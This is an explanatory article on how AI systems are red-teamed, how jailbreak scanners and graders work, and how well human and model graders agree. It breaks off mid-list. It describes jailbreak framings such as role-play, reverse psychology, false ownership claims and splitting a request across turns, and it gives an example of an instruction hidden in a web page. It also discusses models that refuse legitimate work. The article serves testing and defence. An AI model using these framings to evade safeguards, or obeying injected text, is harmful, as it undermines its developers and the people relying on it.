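# Human-in-the-loop behavioural assessment of AI systems and prompt scanning for jailbreak attempts

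## What is assessed, what is scanned, and where people come in

Companies use chat models, which are computer programs that answer requests in ordinary language, to serve customers, write software and tutor students. They want to know what happens when a user tests a model's limits. One way to find out is a behavioural assessment, a structured examination in which people or software check an AI system's behaviour in conversations or tasks against written rules. A prompt scanner works while the system is in use. It reads each prompt (the text a user sends) before or while the model answers, and scores it for signs of a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse.

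An assessment has a human in the loop when a person takes part in the procedure. Much of that person's work is red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail, with its owner's permission. The attacks that red-teamers find are also used to train prompt scanners, so a scanner can miss the same kinds of attack that the testers missed.

### How a model comes to refuse

Language models learn to refuse requests late in their training. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), describes a typical training sequence. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model a huge quantity of internet text, much of it poor, and the model learns only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). At this stage it can continue a recipe or a fraudulent email about equally well. The developer then uses supervised fine-tuning to train it on a much smaller set of ideal answers. Next, people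 compare alternative answers, a separate reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and reinforcement learning shifts the chat model towards answers with a high predicted reward. If people keep preferring a polite refusal to a guide to burglary, the chat model learns to refuse such requests.

The model learns which requests to refuse by generalising from the developer's examples, with varying success, rather than by checking a list of forbidden topics. What it learned in pre-training also stays largely in place, which is why NIST warns that attackers can try to recover or re-enable abilities that later training curbed.

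Many operators therefore add a guardrail, meaning any filter outside the model that checks its inputs or outputs. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, lists the model's own safety behaviour and its guardrails as separate things for an attacker to get round. A prompt scanner is one kind of guardrail. An exchange classifier is a scanner that judges the model's answer together with the prompt. 0DIN's *SusFactor*, a commercial scanner, sits between the user and the model and scores each prompt from 0 to 1. 0DIN treats scores of 0.5 and above as suspicious and leaves the operator to block, reject or merely log the prompt. A guardrail helps most when it and the model fail on different prompts, but it can also stop a harmless request that the model would have answered properly.

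### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something it was trained to refuse. For example, a publisher might train a chat model never to give away the endings of its detective novels. A reader asks who the murderer is and gets a refusal, then puts the question inside a made-up story and gets the name. A universal jailbreak would be one strategy that worked for most or all of the novels. A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of the application's owner or user. For example, a restaurant owner might hide a line on the restaurant's web page telling any AI system to call the soup the best in Europe, and an assistant asked to summarise the page then does so.

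The reader in the first story is trying to get around the model's restrictions, whereas the holidaymaker is the victim. NIST attributes the holidaymaker's problem to the fact that instructions and data reach a language model through the same channel, so text that somebody else wrote can be treated as a command. It compares the flaw to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. When the text arrives through a web page or document that the system reads, NIST calls the attack indirect prompt injection.

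Even so, people use the two terms loosely. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) complained that people kept writing "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. Real Python, a teaching site for programmers, distinguishes the two by what the attack targets, not how it arrives. It acknowledges that they overlap and that OWASP, whose list of security risks many developers follow, treats one as a form of the other. NIST itself describes an attacker who injects a jailbreak.

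0DIN, Mozilla's bug-bounty programme for generative AI, pays outsiders to find and report security flaws. Payment depends on the type of flaw, so the programme has to define each type. Its *Program Scope* classes a flaw that affects only the model's output as a jailbreak. An application flaw has to begin with a prompt injection and end in an unauthorised action, such as reading or changing data or running code. 0DIN's October 2026 terms rate a guardrail jailbreak from low to high severity, which usually means at most $5,000, while unauthorised code execution can reach $15,000. The restaurant's trick would not count as an application flaw under this definition, because the assistant only wrote a silly sentence. Anyone comparing scanners therefore needs to know which definition the labels were based on. They also need to know what text each scanner receives, because one that receives only what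 the user types cannot detect anything on the restaurant's page.

### Role-play and reverse psychology

The categories that 0DIN uses for jailbreaks come from interviews held within about two months of ChatGPT's release. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2025), in *Summon a demon and bind it*, report on 28 people who made language models misbehave on purpose. They ranged from professional red-teamers and professors to someone who kept the inventory at a cannabis farm. The researchers approached the most active people in online discussions first and asked each of them for further names. Most worked on their own time, out of curiosity or for fun, so few would fit the strict sense of red-teaming with the owner's permission. From 1,603 minutes of video the team drew more than 2,000 passages, tagged them, and sorted the approaches into 35 techniques under 12 strategies and five categories. (One technique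 appears under two strategies, so there are really 34 names.)

The category "language" covers changes to the code, format or style of a prompt, and includes prompt injection, one of the twelve strategies. "Rhetoric" covers the kinds of persuasion people use on each other. In "possible worlds", the prompter imagines a setting with different ethics or physics, while in "fictionalizing", the prompter borrows an existing genre or character. "Stratagems" covers the remaining tricks, many of which rely on some knowledge of how models work.

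The study is a rich record of what skilled people were trying, but it has no success rates. Inie and colleagues also mostly avoid counting how many participants held a view, because they say interviews of this kind cannot support statistics. They write that many of the techniques no longer work on the most popular models. One interviewee guessed that attacks based on real ambiguity about what answer is appropriate would keep working longer than blunt orders to ignore instructions. Role-play is a fairly good example of such ambiguity, since whether a villain's speech is acceptable depends on the book.

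0DIN's *Jailbreak Taxonomy* takes its three levels (category, strategy, technique) from Inie, Stray and Derczynski's 2023 preprint, which preceded the journal version. Two framings from it recur in discussions of scanners.

Role-play framing puts a request inside a persona or story so that it looks like fiction or another person's speech. In 0DIN's *Fictionalizing*, the user has the model assume a role, and that role's character and moral code then influence its answers. Inie and colleagues also include users taking on a role themselves, for instance by claiming some authority.

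Reverse-psychology framing means asking for the opposite of what one wants, or challenging the model's caution, in the hope of getting the refused content. The two classifications define it differently. In 0DIN's *Reverse Psychology*, the user suggests the opposite of what they want. Inie and colleagues use the same label, in the same place in the hierarchy, for a prompter who claims to be fighting the good fight. Their example is a participant who told the model he was trying to do the right thing, then wondered aloud whether that was reverse psychology. Two teams using different definitions could therefore report quite different amounts of it in the same set of prompts. 0DIN calls the technique particularly effective but gives no figure.

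Personas and reverse psychology are both ordinary ways of talking. 0DIN's *Personas*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks, gives a friendly teacher, a technical expert and a historical figure as examples. A novelist may need a convincing poisoner, a hospital trainer may ask a model to play an abusive patient so that nurses can practise, and a bank may want a plausible fraudster for a staff course. PsyBlog's *Reverse Psychology* mentions therapists who ask an anxious client to worry harder, which can ease the worry. Some requests that resemble reverse psychology are almost certainly literal, such as a reader's "don't tell me how it ends".

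So the form of a prompt does not prove intent, even when the prompt is unmistakably a jailbreak. The people Inie and colleagues interviewed typed such prompts and said they wished nobody any harm. In its summary of the SusFactor paper, 0DIN describes a high score as confidence that a prompt "has malicious intent". That overstates what software can infer from the words alone. The score is better read as a measure of how closely a prompt resembles the prompts that someone labelled as attacks.

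### Tester, grader, reviewer

People can take part in these procedures in three roles. A tester writes prompts to try to make the system fail. A grader decides whether the system's behaviour broke the written rules, and how badly. A reviewer reads the prompts that a scanner has flagged in live use and decides which were real jailbreak attempts.

Bug bounties separate testing from grading. Mozilla's *0Din* (2024) describes a process in which an outside researcher finds and reports a flaw, and 0DIN's team then verifies it and assesses its impact. The current terms allow about two weeks for this and exclude anyone who works for the product's maker or contributed to the flaw. OpenAI's own bug-bounty teams sort incoming reports. The separation is sensible because testers who are paid per finding have a reason to count too many things as failures.

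Grading responses requires rules, written beforehand, for what counts as a failure. One interviewee in Inie and colleagues' study described people who request the same answer a hundred times, get something toxic twelve times, and announce that the model is 12% toxic. Without such rules, it is unclear whether that counts as one failure, twelve or none. Graders also have to consider context. Inie and colleagues argue that a user who goads a model for twenty turns into saying something rude is unlikely to be much hurt by it, while private information that leaks on the twentieth turn is still a serious leak. An LLM judge, which is a language model that grades prompts or responses by written criteria, can do part of this work.

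A reviewer has less information than a grader, who usually knows that a tester was attacking the system and what the tester was after. The reviewer sees only a stranger's prompt, perhaps with some of the surrounding conversation, and must decide, for example, whether a question about poisoning is really for a novel.

### From assessments to scanners and back

These roles form a cycle. Assessments produce examples of prompts that got past a model's safeguards. Developers use some of these examples to train scanners and others to test them. The scanners then flag doubtful prompts in live traffic for people to judge, and the judged prompts become new examples.

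0DIN, by its own account, uses attacks found by people to train a scanner. It says that more than 2,000 researchers looked for jailbreaks and prompt injections over two years, and that every submission went into a dataset it calls the Threat Feed. *SusFactor*, by Silverstein, Golub and colleagues, describes the scanner that 0DIN's staff trained on that feed and public datasets. The product page lists 874 verified submissions, which is few compared with the traffic of a busy service and may be one reason for adding the public data. On the same page, 0DIN invites visitors to try the scanner and reserves the right to learn from what they type. University researchers have also used human attacks to inform detection, on a smaller scale. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues ran a structured red-teaming challenge and built a taxonomy for jailbreak detection from the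 results.

The cycle has to repeat because attackers change their methods. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) likens jailbreak detectors to antivirus software, which should stop known attacks and, with luck, some new ones. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks* (2025) proposes deploying basic protection against a new threat as soon as someone identifies it, then better-trained detectors once enough data is available.

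The step from scanner back to people is the easiest one to skip. An operator who logs suspicious prompts and never reads them learns nothing from them. 0DIN advises customers to collect prompts from their own traffic, labelled as attacks or as harmless, and to use these to choose the score at which the scanner should react. Somebody has to supply the labels. Using one's own traffic also avoids a trap in testing, since a scanner looks better than it is when the test contains prompts from its training.

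A scanner's detection rate is the share of real jailbreak attempts that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags. Lowering the score at which the scanner flags a prompt usually raises both rates, so readers need both to judge how well it works.

The reviewer's workload depends on how rare attacks are, as well as on the scanner's detection and false positive rates. Suppose a service receives 10,000 prompts in a day, ten of which are circumvention attempts, and its scanner has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. The scanner flags nine of the ten attempts and about 100 of the 9,990 harmless prompts. The reviewer therefore opens about 109 prompts, of which roughly one in twelve is an attempt, and can find the tenth attempt only by sampling prompts that the scanner let through.

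## How the services carry out an assessment

Most public information about paid assessments comes from the companies that sell them. One of the more detailed accounts is *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* by Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), a November post on the blog of Scale AI, which tests models for AI developers, businesses and public bodies. It explains how, before a model is released, people experienced in attacking computer systems try to get it to help them under controlled conditions. The post is also an advertisement. Oathout and colleagues begin with a week of failures at Microsoft, the US aviation authority and three large banks, acknowledge that ordinary faults caused them, and ask the reader to imagine that someone had caused them on purpose.

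### Agreeing what to test

Before anyone writes a prompt, the client and the testers have to agree on which system to attack and what counts as a failure. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, by researchers at Scale AI, argues that testers should work from a clear safety specification for the product and realistic assumptions about who might attack it. It also recommends testing the product as people use it, because laboratory tests can miss weaknesses that appear only in the finished system. Oathout and colleagues apply this to cyber misuse. Attackers use a model as a coding agent, which writes and runs code, so the red team should test it that way too, and security experts should judge whether what the agent built is dangerous.

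The list of failures depends on the product. A tutoring service for children, for example, needs different answers to a question about fatal doses than a reference tool for hospital pharmacists does. Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness*, a ranking of models on 1,000 human-written prompts that the company had retired by January 2025, avoided these differences by covering only harms that nearly every provider would want to prevent. That approach can work for a public ranking, but a client paying for an assessment usually wants to know about its own product.

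Cybersecurity is a hard case because defenders need the same knowledge and tools as attackers. A port scanner lists the points at which a network accepts connections, which helps a security team close the ones nobody needs but also helps a criminal look for a way in. The topic of a request is therefore a poor guide to its harm. Oathout and colleagues compare an explanation of how ransomware works with a working piece of ransomware, which is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Only the second can lock up a hospital's records, though both concern the same topic. A model that refused every request on the topic would mostly fail developers, students and defenders, who Oathout and colleagues say are the overwhelming majority of the people asking.

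Scale's taxonomy for this field lists eight kinds of attacker capability, from reconnaissance to data theft, and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A client can ask which of the 160 combinations the testers tried.

### Scoring the request before the answer

Under Scale's written scoring rules, graders ask two questions about every conversation. The first is what the user asked for, which Oathout and colleagues call the request posture. Graders score it from the prompt alone, before reading the model's response, because the same prompt looks more malicious when the answer is dangerous than when it is harmless. For example, a grader who saw the whole exchange might judge a vague question about a company's login page hostile simply because the model replied with a plan for breaking in.

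The second question is how much closer the response brought the user to causing harm. This is called capability uplift, and graders measure it by what the user would still have to supply. Someone who receives an explanation of an attack still has to write the code and find a target, whereas someone who receives working code only has to find a target. Graders can answer this question more consistently than whether a response is "dangerous", but they have to know the field well enough to judge how much work remains.

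The two scores together set the severity of a finding, which Scale rates as P0 (critical), P1 (high) or P2 (medium). When a request is more harmful, less help from the model counts as a failure. Suppose one user wants to check their own code for security holes and another wants to find holes in the systems of a company they name. The model gives both the same working program for finding security holes. Scale rates the first case as a medium finding and the second as a critical one. In the second case, the model would have failed even if it had only described a method.

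In the first case, the user asked for a tool to check their own code and got one that works. According to the source, this is still a finding because a model can fail on a defensive question if it returns working attack code. A model also fails, by the same account, if it refuses a legitimate request, so it presumably passes by giving help that stops short of working attack code. Where the help should stop is a matter of judgement, and the source recommends that clients decide this before testing starts, since writing code is one of the most common legitimate uses of AI.

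Attackers often invent cover stories, so graders score a request on what it asks for, even if the user presents it as fiction or claims to be a penetration tester (someone companies pay to break into their systems). Role-play framing should therefore make no difference to the first score. For example, if a user asks for a scene in a novel where a villain explains to an apprentice how to get into a particular bank's network, graders should score it as a request for instructions on getting into that network.

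The rule leaves some room for lying. A grader cannot check whether a user owns the code or is a penetration tester, but in Scale's scheme only the claim of ownership lowers the severity, perhaps because it describes the task rather than just the person. An attacker who falsely claimed to own every target could still get a tool out of a weak model. The red team would record that as a medium finding, which the developer would probably fix later than a critical one.

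Reverse-psychology framing is harder to score this way because the user's literal request is harmless. The grader has to infer the real request without the model's answer as a clue, and two careful graders could easily disagree.

Attackers may also spread a task over several innocent-looking requests, so Scale's graders judge all the messages in a conversation together. A grader who marked each answer separately might record three passes for a model that had supplied a working tool in three parts. Judging the whole conversation takes more time and requires a grader who can see how the parts fit together. It also makes it harder to hide the model's answers from graders while they score the user's requests, because a user's fifth message often makes sense only after reading the model's fourth reply.

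To catch needless refusals, the red team writes four versions of one topic and checks that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) on national security and public safety, uses a simpler method that pairs each of more than 1,000 expert-written adversarial prompts with a harmless counterpart. It scores every model on how much it tends to produce potentially harmful content and, separately, on how much it tends to refuse harmless requests. A model that refused everything would get the best possible score for harmful content but the worst possible score for refusals.

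Some evidence suggests that current models would do poorly on the four-version check. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports on DualChem, a set of 600 realistic chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale developed it with the US government's AI standards centre and tested about 30 models, which usually answered even when they had recognised a question as potentially dual-use. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research, had expected more refusals when the risk was high and the benefit low, but did not find this pattern.

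### Writing and marking the prompts

People wrote the prompts in Scale's test sets. The writers for *Adversarial Robustness* used slang, memes and indirect cultural references, as well as fiction and appeals to authority. Their prompts averaged 290 characters with a standard deviation of 418, so most were short and a few were very long. The length varied partly because fictional scenes take space to set up.

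Some subjects need writers from outside the company. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) describes how OpenAI has worked with outside specialists on its major releases since the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. An expert can write a more realistic prompt in their own field and tell whether the answer would work.

Software does much of the marking. In *Fortress*, each prompt has its own rubric, a list of what to look for in the answers, and a panel of LLM judges applies it. Scale considers this more reliable than general rules or a keyword search. micro1, another company that tests models, says its annotators labelled each prompt for intent, type of risk and cultural or linguistic context, scored the responses on a five-point severity scale, and added notes on details such as partial refusals and jailbreaks that took several turns.

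A provider's reported number of prompts may actually be its number of responses. micro1 reports 740 evaluated prompts and says that it tried each one on all five models, but it also reports 130 to 159 responses per model. Five models with about 148 responses each would make 740, so 740 is probably the number of responses, and there were probably closer to 150 different prompts. The unequal totals also suggest that some models' results don't cover the full set.

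### Scale's run of September 2026

Oathout and colleagues report that in September 2026 Scale ran 1,849 human-written prompts about cyber misuse against six models. The prompts covered all eight capabilities and all 20 tactics. An LLM judge marked a response as a violation if it was suited to attack and specific enough to act on.

The worst result came from an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It produced a violation on 44% of the prompts, or roughly 814. The closed frontier models, which are among the most advanced and whose developers keep the files private, all stayed under 16%. The best two stayed under 1%, or at most 18 prompts each.

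With this many prompts, chance matters little. If one treats them as a random sample of similar prompts, the margin of error on the 44% is only about two percentage points either way. There are more serious reasons for caution:

- An LLM judge did the marking, so the figures depend on how well its marks match those of a human expert.
- Each prompt was a single message. The run could not test what happens when an attacker splits a job across a conversation, and it gives little idea of how the models would behave as coding agents.
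- A violation is a simple yes or no. A mild lapse and a critical one count equally towards the 44%, unlike in the scheme that Scale recommends for grading.
- The prompts all concerned misuse. A model could have reached 0% by refusing every question about security.

Scale also sells this kind of testing, and its clients include frontier laboratories, whose type of model did well in the comparison. The broad contrast is still probably real, because a gap between 44% and less than 1% is too wide for the judge's mistakes to explain, unless the judge treated the models very differently. A gap of two or three points between two closed models would be much less convincing without human grading.

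The paper uses the result to argue against overcautious models. It argues that if a frontier model refuses to explain a port scanner, the developer loses help and the attacker moves to a more permissive model. The run supports the claim that permissive models are available, but it did not examine whether real attackers switch to them or whether their answers would be as useful to attackers as a frontier model's.

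### Reporting and retesting

To reproduce each failure, a developer needs the report to include the conversation, the version of the system, the two scores and the reasons for them. The developer can use the severity of each failure to decide what to fix first. After a fix, somebody has to check whether the attack still works and whether the model now refuses requests it used to answer properly.

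Software can repeat such checks with little effort. Promptfoo, a popular testing tool, started in 2024 as an open-source project. Techzine's *OpenAI announces acquisition of AI testing startup Promptfoo* explains that a team writes its prompts, expected outputs and marking criteria into configuration files. Promptfoo runs the prompts on one or more models and checks the results against the criteria. The team can run the same files on a new version before releasing it. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026), which compares 16 products based on their published details, advises buyers to check that a tool can run on every release instead of once a year.

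Repeating old prompts is a weak test, because the developer may have trained the model on them. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they do well on familiar questions without improving much on others. Scale kept the DualChem questions private for this reason. In a retest, human testers should therefore write new prompts of the same kind, because rerunning the old ones can only show that those prompts no longer work.

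### Psychology, insurance and research grants

Other organisations offer different services under similar names. AI Behavioral Trainer is a product that uses ideas from psychology to diagnose a model's behaviour. According to AiDOOS's online marketplace listing, *AI Behavioral Trainer*, it finds hidden assumptions and inconsistencies in a model's reasoning, traces the causes of unexpected outputs and catches unusual cases that standard tests miss. An initial analysis takes two to seven days, and buyers can also hire experts to interpret the findings.

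The listing describes what AiDOOS offers but includes very little about whether it works. It names no psychological theory, test or customer. Its "Proven Results" are numbers with no unit or measurement method, such as 78 for increased detection of failures. The figure for reduced safety incidents is 65 in one place and 82 in another. A table compares the product with a medical report translator, a data-capture tool for the car industry and a content-writing aid, none of which seems to test AI systems.

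Psychology may well be useful to testers, since many of the techniques Inie and colleagues recorded are forms of persuasion that people use on each other. AiDOOS makes the more ambitious claim that psychological principles can explain why a model went wrong. To support that claim, it would need to show, for example, that its diagnoses predicted failures the analysts had not yet seen.

Armilla's *Assess Risk With the AI Experts* offers to test a system's accuracy, fairness and resilience, partly by red-teaming. Armilla's specialists then help the client fix the problems they find. The client can display a public seal, and the assessment feeds into an insurance policy or a warranty from Armilla.

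Armilla publishes statements from named customers that give a fair idea of why companies buy its assessments. The chief executive of Private AI says the verification and warranty helped the company sell to large enterprises. A co-founder of Accend needed an independent audit to answer a large financial company's request for proposals. hireEZ's lawyer mentions a bias assessment that helped the company align voluntarily with a New York City law. These statements are evidence that the assessments satisfied buyers and their customers, but they include no count of flaws found or missed and no comparison with what happened to the systems afterwards.

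In principle, insurance gives an assessor a good reason to be strict, because an insurer that overlooks a flaw may have to pay for the damage. How strong this reason is depends on which failures the policy covers, how much it pays and whether the assessor or another company bears the loss. But an assessor also has a reason to be lenient, since turning clients away means selling fewer policies. Comparing claims records with the earlier assessments would give better evidence than testimonials.

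Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance, or EXTRA, is a program through which the company pays outsiders, not a service it sells. Siva Kumar, who heads Microsoft's AI red team, announced it on July 27 in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Launches Flurry of AI Security Initiatives to Combat AI-Enabled Threats* (2026) describes its two parts. Microsoft is funding AI safety research at 18 university laboratories on six continents, without conditions on products or results. It is also assembling a network of specialists in languages, cultures, technical fields or attack methods that its own staff may not cover well.

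The second part addresses a gap, because a tester who isn't fluent in a language will struggle to write a convincing persona in it or to notice when an answer is dangerous. Only EXTRA's design and the number of laboratories are documented. Microsoft's claim that the alliance improves testing was a forecast at the time of the announcement. The grants may lead to research unrelated to Microsoft's own models, since the laboratories are free to choose.

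### Who pays and who owns the tester

In most of these arrangements, the company under test chooses and pays the assessor. Unlike a bug-bounty hunter, an assessor who works for a fee and hopes for another contract has a reason to report too few failures, particularly if the client wants a good result to show customers.

Among the six commercial platforms in Agent Security Index's comparison, Adversa AI, Gray Swan and Enkrypt AI offer both red-teaming and some form of protection for systems in use. The two products can share attack data, but selling both gives a firm a reason to emphasise problems that its own guardrail catches. A buyer can reduce this conflict of interest by having a different firm retest the system once the guardrail is in place.

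OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was buying Promptfoo, though Techzine noted that the deal had not yet closed. By November 9, Agent Security Index was describing Promptfoo as part of OpenAI. OpenAI said that more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies used the platform. RTTNews' *OpenAI Acquires Cybersecurity Startup Promptfoo To Boost AI Agent Security* (2026) adds that developers use the tools to compare models from different companies, including Anthropic and Google, so OpenAI now owns a tool used to compare its models with its competitors'.

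The open-source version, which OpenAI has said it will continue to support, poses less of a risk than it sounds. Anyone can read its code, change the tests and run them against any model, so a bias towards OpenAI would be fairly easy to find. Users have less protection against gradual changes, for example in which attacks the owner adds or which rival products it supports.

Other testing companies have found buyers too. Agent Security Index lists Zscaler as the owner of SPLX and Anaconda as the owner of Enkrypt AI. CrowdStrike has agreed to buy Dreadnode but had not completed the purchase by November 9. None of these buyers is a leading developer of chat models, so the conflict is less direct than with OpenAI. The Information's *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business* reported that OpenAI was also in early talks to buy Trail of Bits, a security firm that finds and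 fixes flaws in open-source software. The report relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter, and early talks often end without a deal.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first outside organisations to examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The protocols cover a secure on-site environment, disputes, conflicts of interest, cool-off periods and publication. These are sensible subjects to cover, because an assessor who might soon want a job at OpenAI has a reason to be lenient, and a critical finding does the public little good if the company can keep it secret. However, OpenAI set up the arrangement itself and could presumably end it.

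Government agencies can also carry out assessments. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reports that Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to let US and UK government institutes test their models before release. The institutes have national security expertise that private testers may lack, and they don't depend on sales to the developers. But they concentrate on national security and large-scale threats to public safety, so a bank that wants to know how its customer-service assistant handles a persistent user would still need to test it or pay someone else to.

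### What Illinois will require

Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026) describes Illinois Senate Bill 315, signed in early July 2026, as the first law in the United States to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers' safety practices. The requirement takes effect on January 1, 2028, and applies to developers that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that comparable laws in California and New York require developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but do not require an audit. The Illinois attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

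The developer still chooses and pays its auditor. The Senate's text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* limits this conflict of interest by barring either side from having a financial interest in the other and barring the developer from making payment depend on the result. An audit firm owned by OpenAI could not audit OpenAI, and a company that insured a developer's models probably could not audit that developer. However, the text does not define "financial interest" and plainly allows ordinary fees, so an auditor could still depend on one large client for much of its income.

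The developer must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. It may insist that auditors read them on its premises and restrict note-taking. The report must state whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material departures and assess the developer's internal controls. It must also explain the method, name the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. AiDOOS and Armilla tell the public much less about their assessments.

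Even so, the audit is a check on whether the developer follows the Act's rules and its own published framework for catastrophic risk, not a behavioural assessment. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The framework has to explain how the developer uses outside parties to assess such risks and test its safeguards, so the auditor may well read red-teaming results. But the Act does not require the auditor to attempt any jailbreaks, and most failures that worry an ordinary business are far below the threshold for catastrophic risk.

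OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. TechNet, an industry group, objected to the audits. Its representative, Ninia Linero, quoted in CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*, warned that private firms would be making "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the House, replied that small specialist firms and large international accounting firms could already do the work. Bramwell (2026) argues in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the law describes a profession that does not yet exist.

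Latham & Watkins take a position between the two, expecting a shortage of auditors at first. Financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while the researchers who do may lack experience of formal audits or the independence the Act requires. The firm advises developers to start looking for auditors now, and suggests firms that already audit cybersecurity or algorithms might be able to learn what else they need by 2028.

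## How far human and machine graders agree

An assessment's count of failures depends on judgements that two careful graders might make differently. Researchers check this by giving several graders the same items and measuring how often they agree. Frequent disagreement means that the result depends on who did the grading. Graders who agree may still be making the same mistake.

### Allowing for chance

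The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which two graders agree, but it can mislead when failures are rare. Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 conversations and each marks ten as failures:

| | Second reviewer: failure | Second reviewer: no failure |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: failure | 6 | 4 |
| First reviewer: no failure | 4 | 86 |

They agree on 92 conversations, which sounds excellent. But if each had picked ten at random, they would still have agreed on about 82. Both would fail the same conversation about 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both would pass it about 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

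κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of items on which the graders agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each grader uses each label. For the two reviewers, κ = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each reviewer had marked 50 conversations as failures and they had still agreed on 92, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.84.

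*JailMeter* (2026), a framework for grading jailbreaks, gives the same formula for Fleiss' kappa, which handles more than two graders. Krippendorff's alpha (α) also handles more than two graders, and can count a disagreement between scores of 1 and 5 as worse than one between 4 and 5.

The correction makes a large difference in practice. For *AnimalFarm* (2026), two people labelled AI-generated images of human-like characters as hateful or not. They agreed on 96.0% of the images, but alpha was only 0.562 because one label was much more common than the other. Whether 0.562 is good enough depends on convention. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) cites 0.60 as one common minimum for kappa and says many textbooks recommend 0.80.

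### People grading the same responses

People agree fairly well on whether a model gave an attacker what the attacker wanted. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) uses a set of 400 responses to jailbreaks. Three people had labelled each response as a failed, partial or successful attack, and their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.823. In *GuidedBench* (2025), two experts agreed on 93.43% of 700 responses, though that figure isn't corrected for chance agreement.

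Reviewers can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, had nine reviewers grade the same 40 responses. Reliability was 0.88 for the final verdict but only 0.54 and 0.63 for judgements that feed into it. Under the grading rules, reviewers judge whether a response makes a harmful act seem legitimate and whether it helps someone carry it out. A developer repairing the model needs to know which of these the response did, so the lower figures matter too.

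Agreement falls when the harm is harder to define. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test for harms to disabled people, annotators labelled responses as harmful or safe with an average kappa of 0.31. They agreed most on physical harm and stereotyping. On pity, their kappa was 0.09, barely better than chance.

Experts don't necessarily agree with one another. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 responses to invented mental-health prompts. The psychiatrists used a five-point scale for each of eight factors, such as empathy and the likelihood of harm. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the responses. The correlation ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the factors, and anything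 below 0.40 conventionally counts as poor.

The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses on psychosis, suicide and self-harm, but only modestly more than on the topic where they agreed most. Much of the disagreement came from consistent differences between them. When rating whether a response was clear about the limits of an AI system, one psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, while another gave a mix of 3s, 4s and 5s. In interviews, one said they looked first for anything that could hurt the user, another cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and the third gave more weight to cultural context. Agreeing on eight five-point ratings is harder than agreeing on a single verdict, so the three might well have agreed on which responses were plainly dangerous. But if only one of them had rated the responses, that psychiatrist's view of good care would have been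 reported as a measurement of the model.

Agreement also depends on the model being tested. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people rated how harmful four models' responses were. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.818 for GPT-4o but 0.534 for Claude Sonnet 3.5. This may be because a cautious model's answers all deserve similar scores, so small disagreements make up most of the variation. Whatever the reason, a provider that reports its graders' agreement on one model has not shown that they would agree on a client's model.

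### Language models as judges

Human grading is slow, so large tests mostly use LLM judges. A sensible standard is for a judge to agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, and some judges come close. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people each checked 30 responses for breaches of written criteria. The judge agreed with them 86.7% of the time (κ = 0.71), while pairs of people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (κ = 0.76). *IndicSafeEval* (2026) compares a judge with human graders on persuasive jailbreaks in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi. Kappa was between 0.81 and 0.84 when the graders chose between safe and unsafe, but for Hindi it fell to 0.70 when they used a five-point scale.

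Results vary a lot with the judge and the question:

- In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), one judge had kappas of 0.64 and 0.80 with human labels in two sets of attacks. Another had 0.34 and 0.57 on the same sets.
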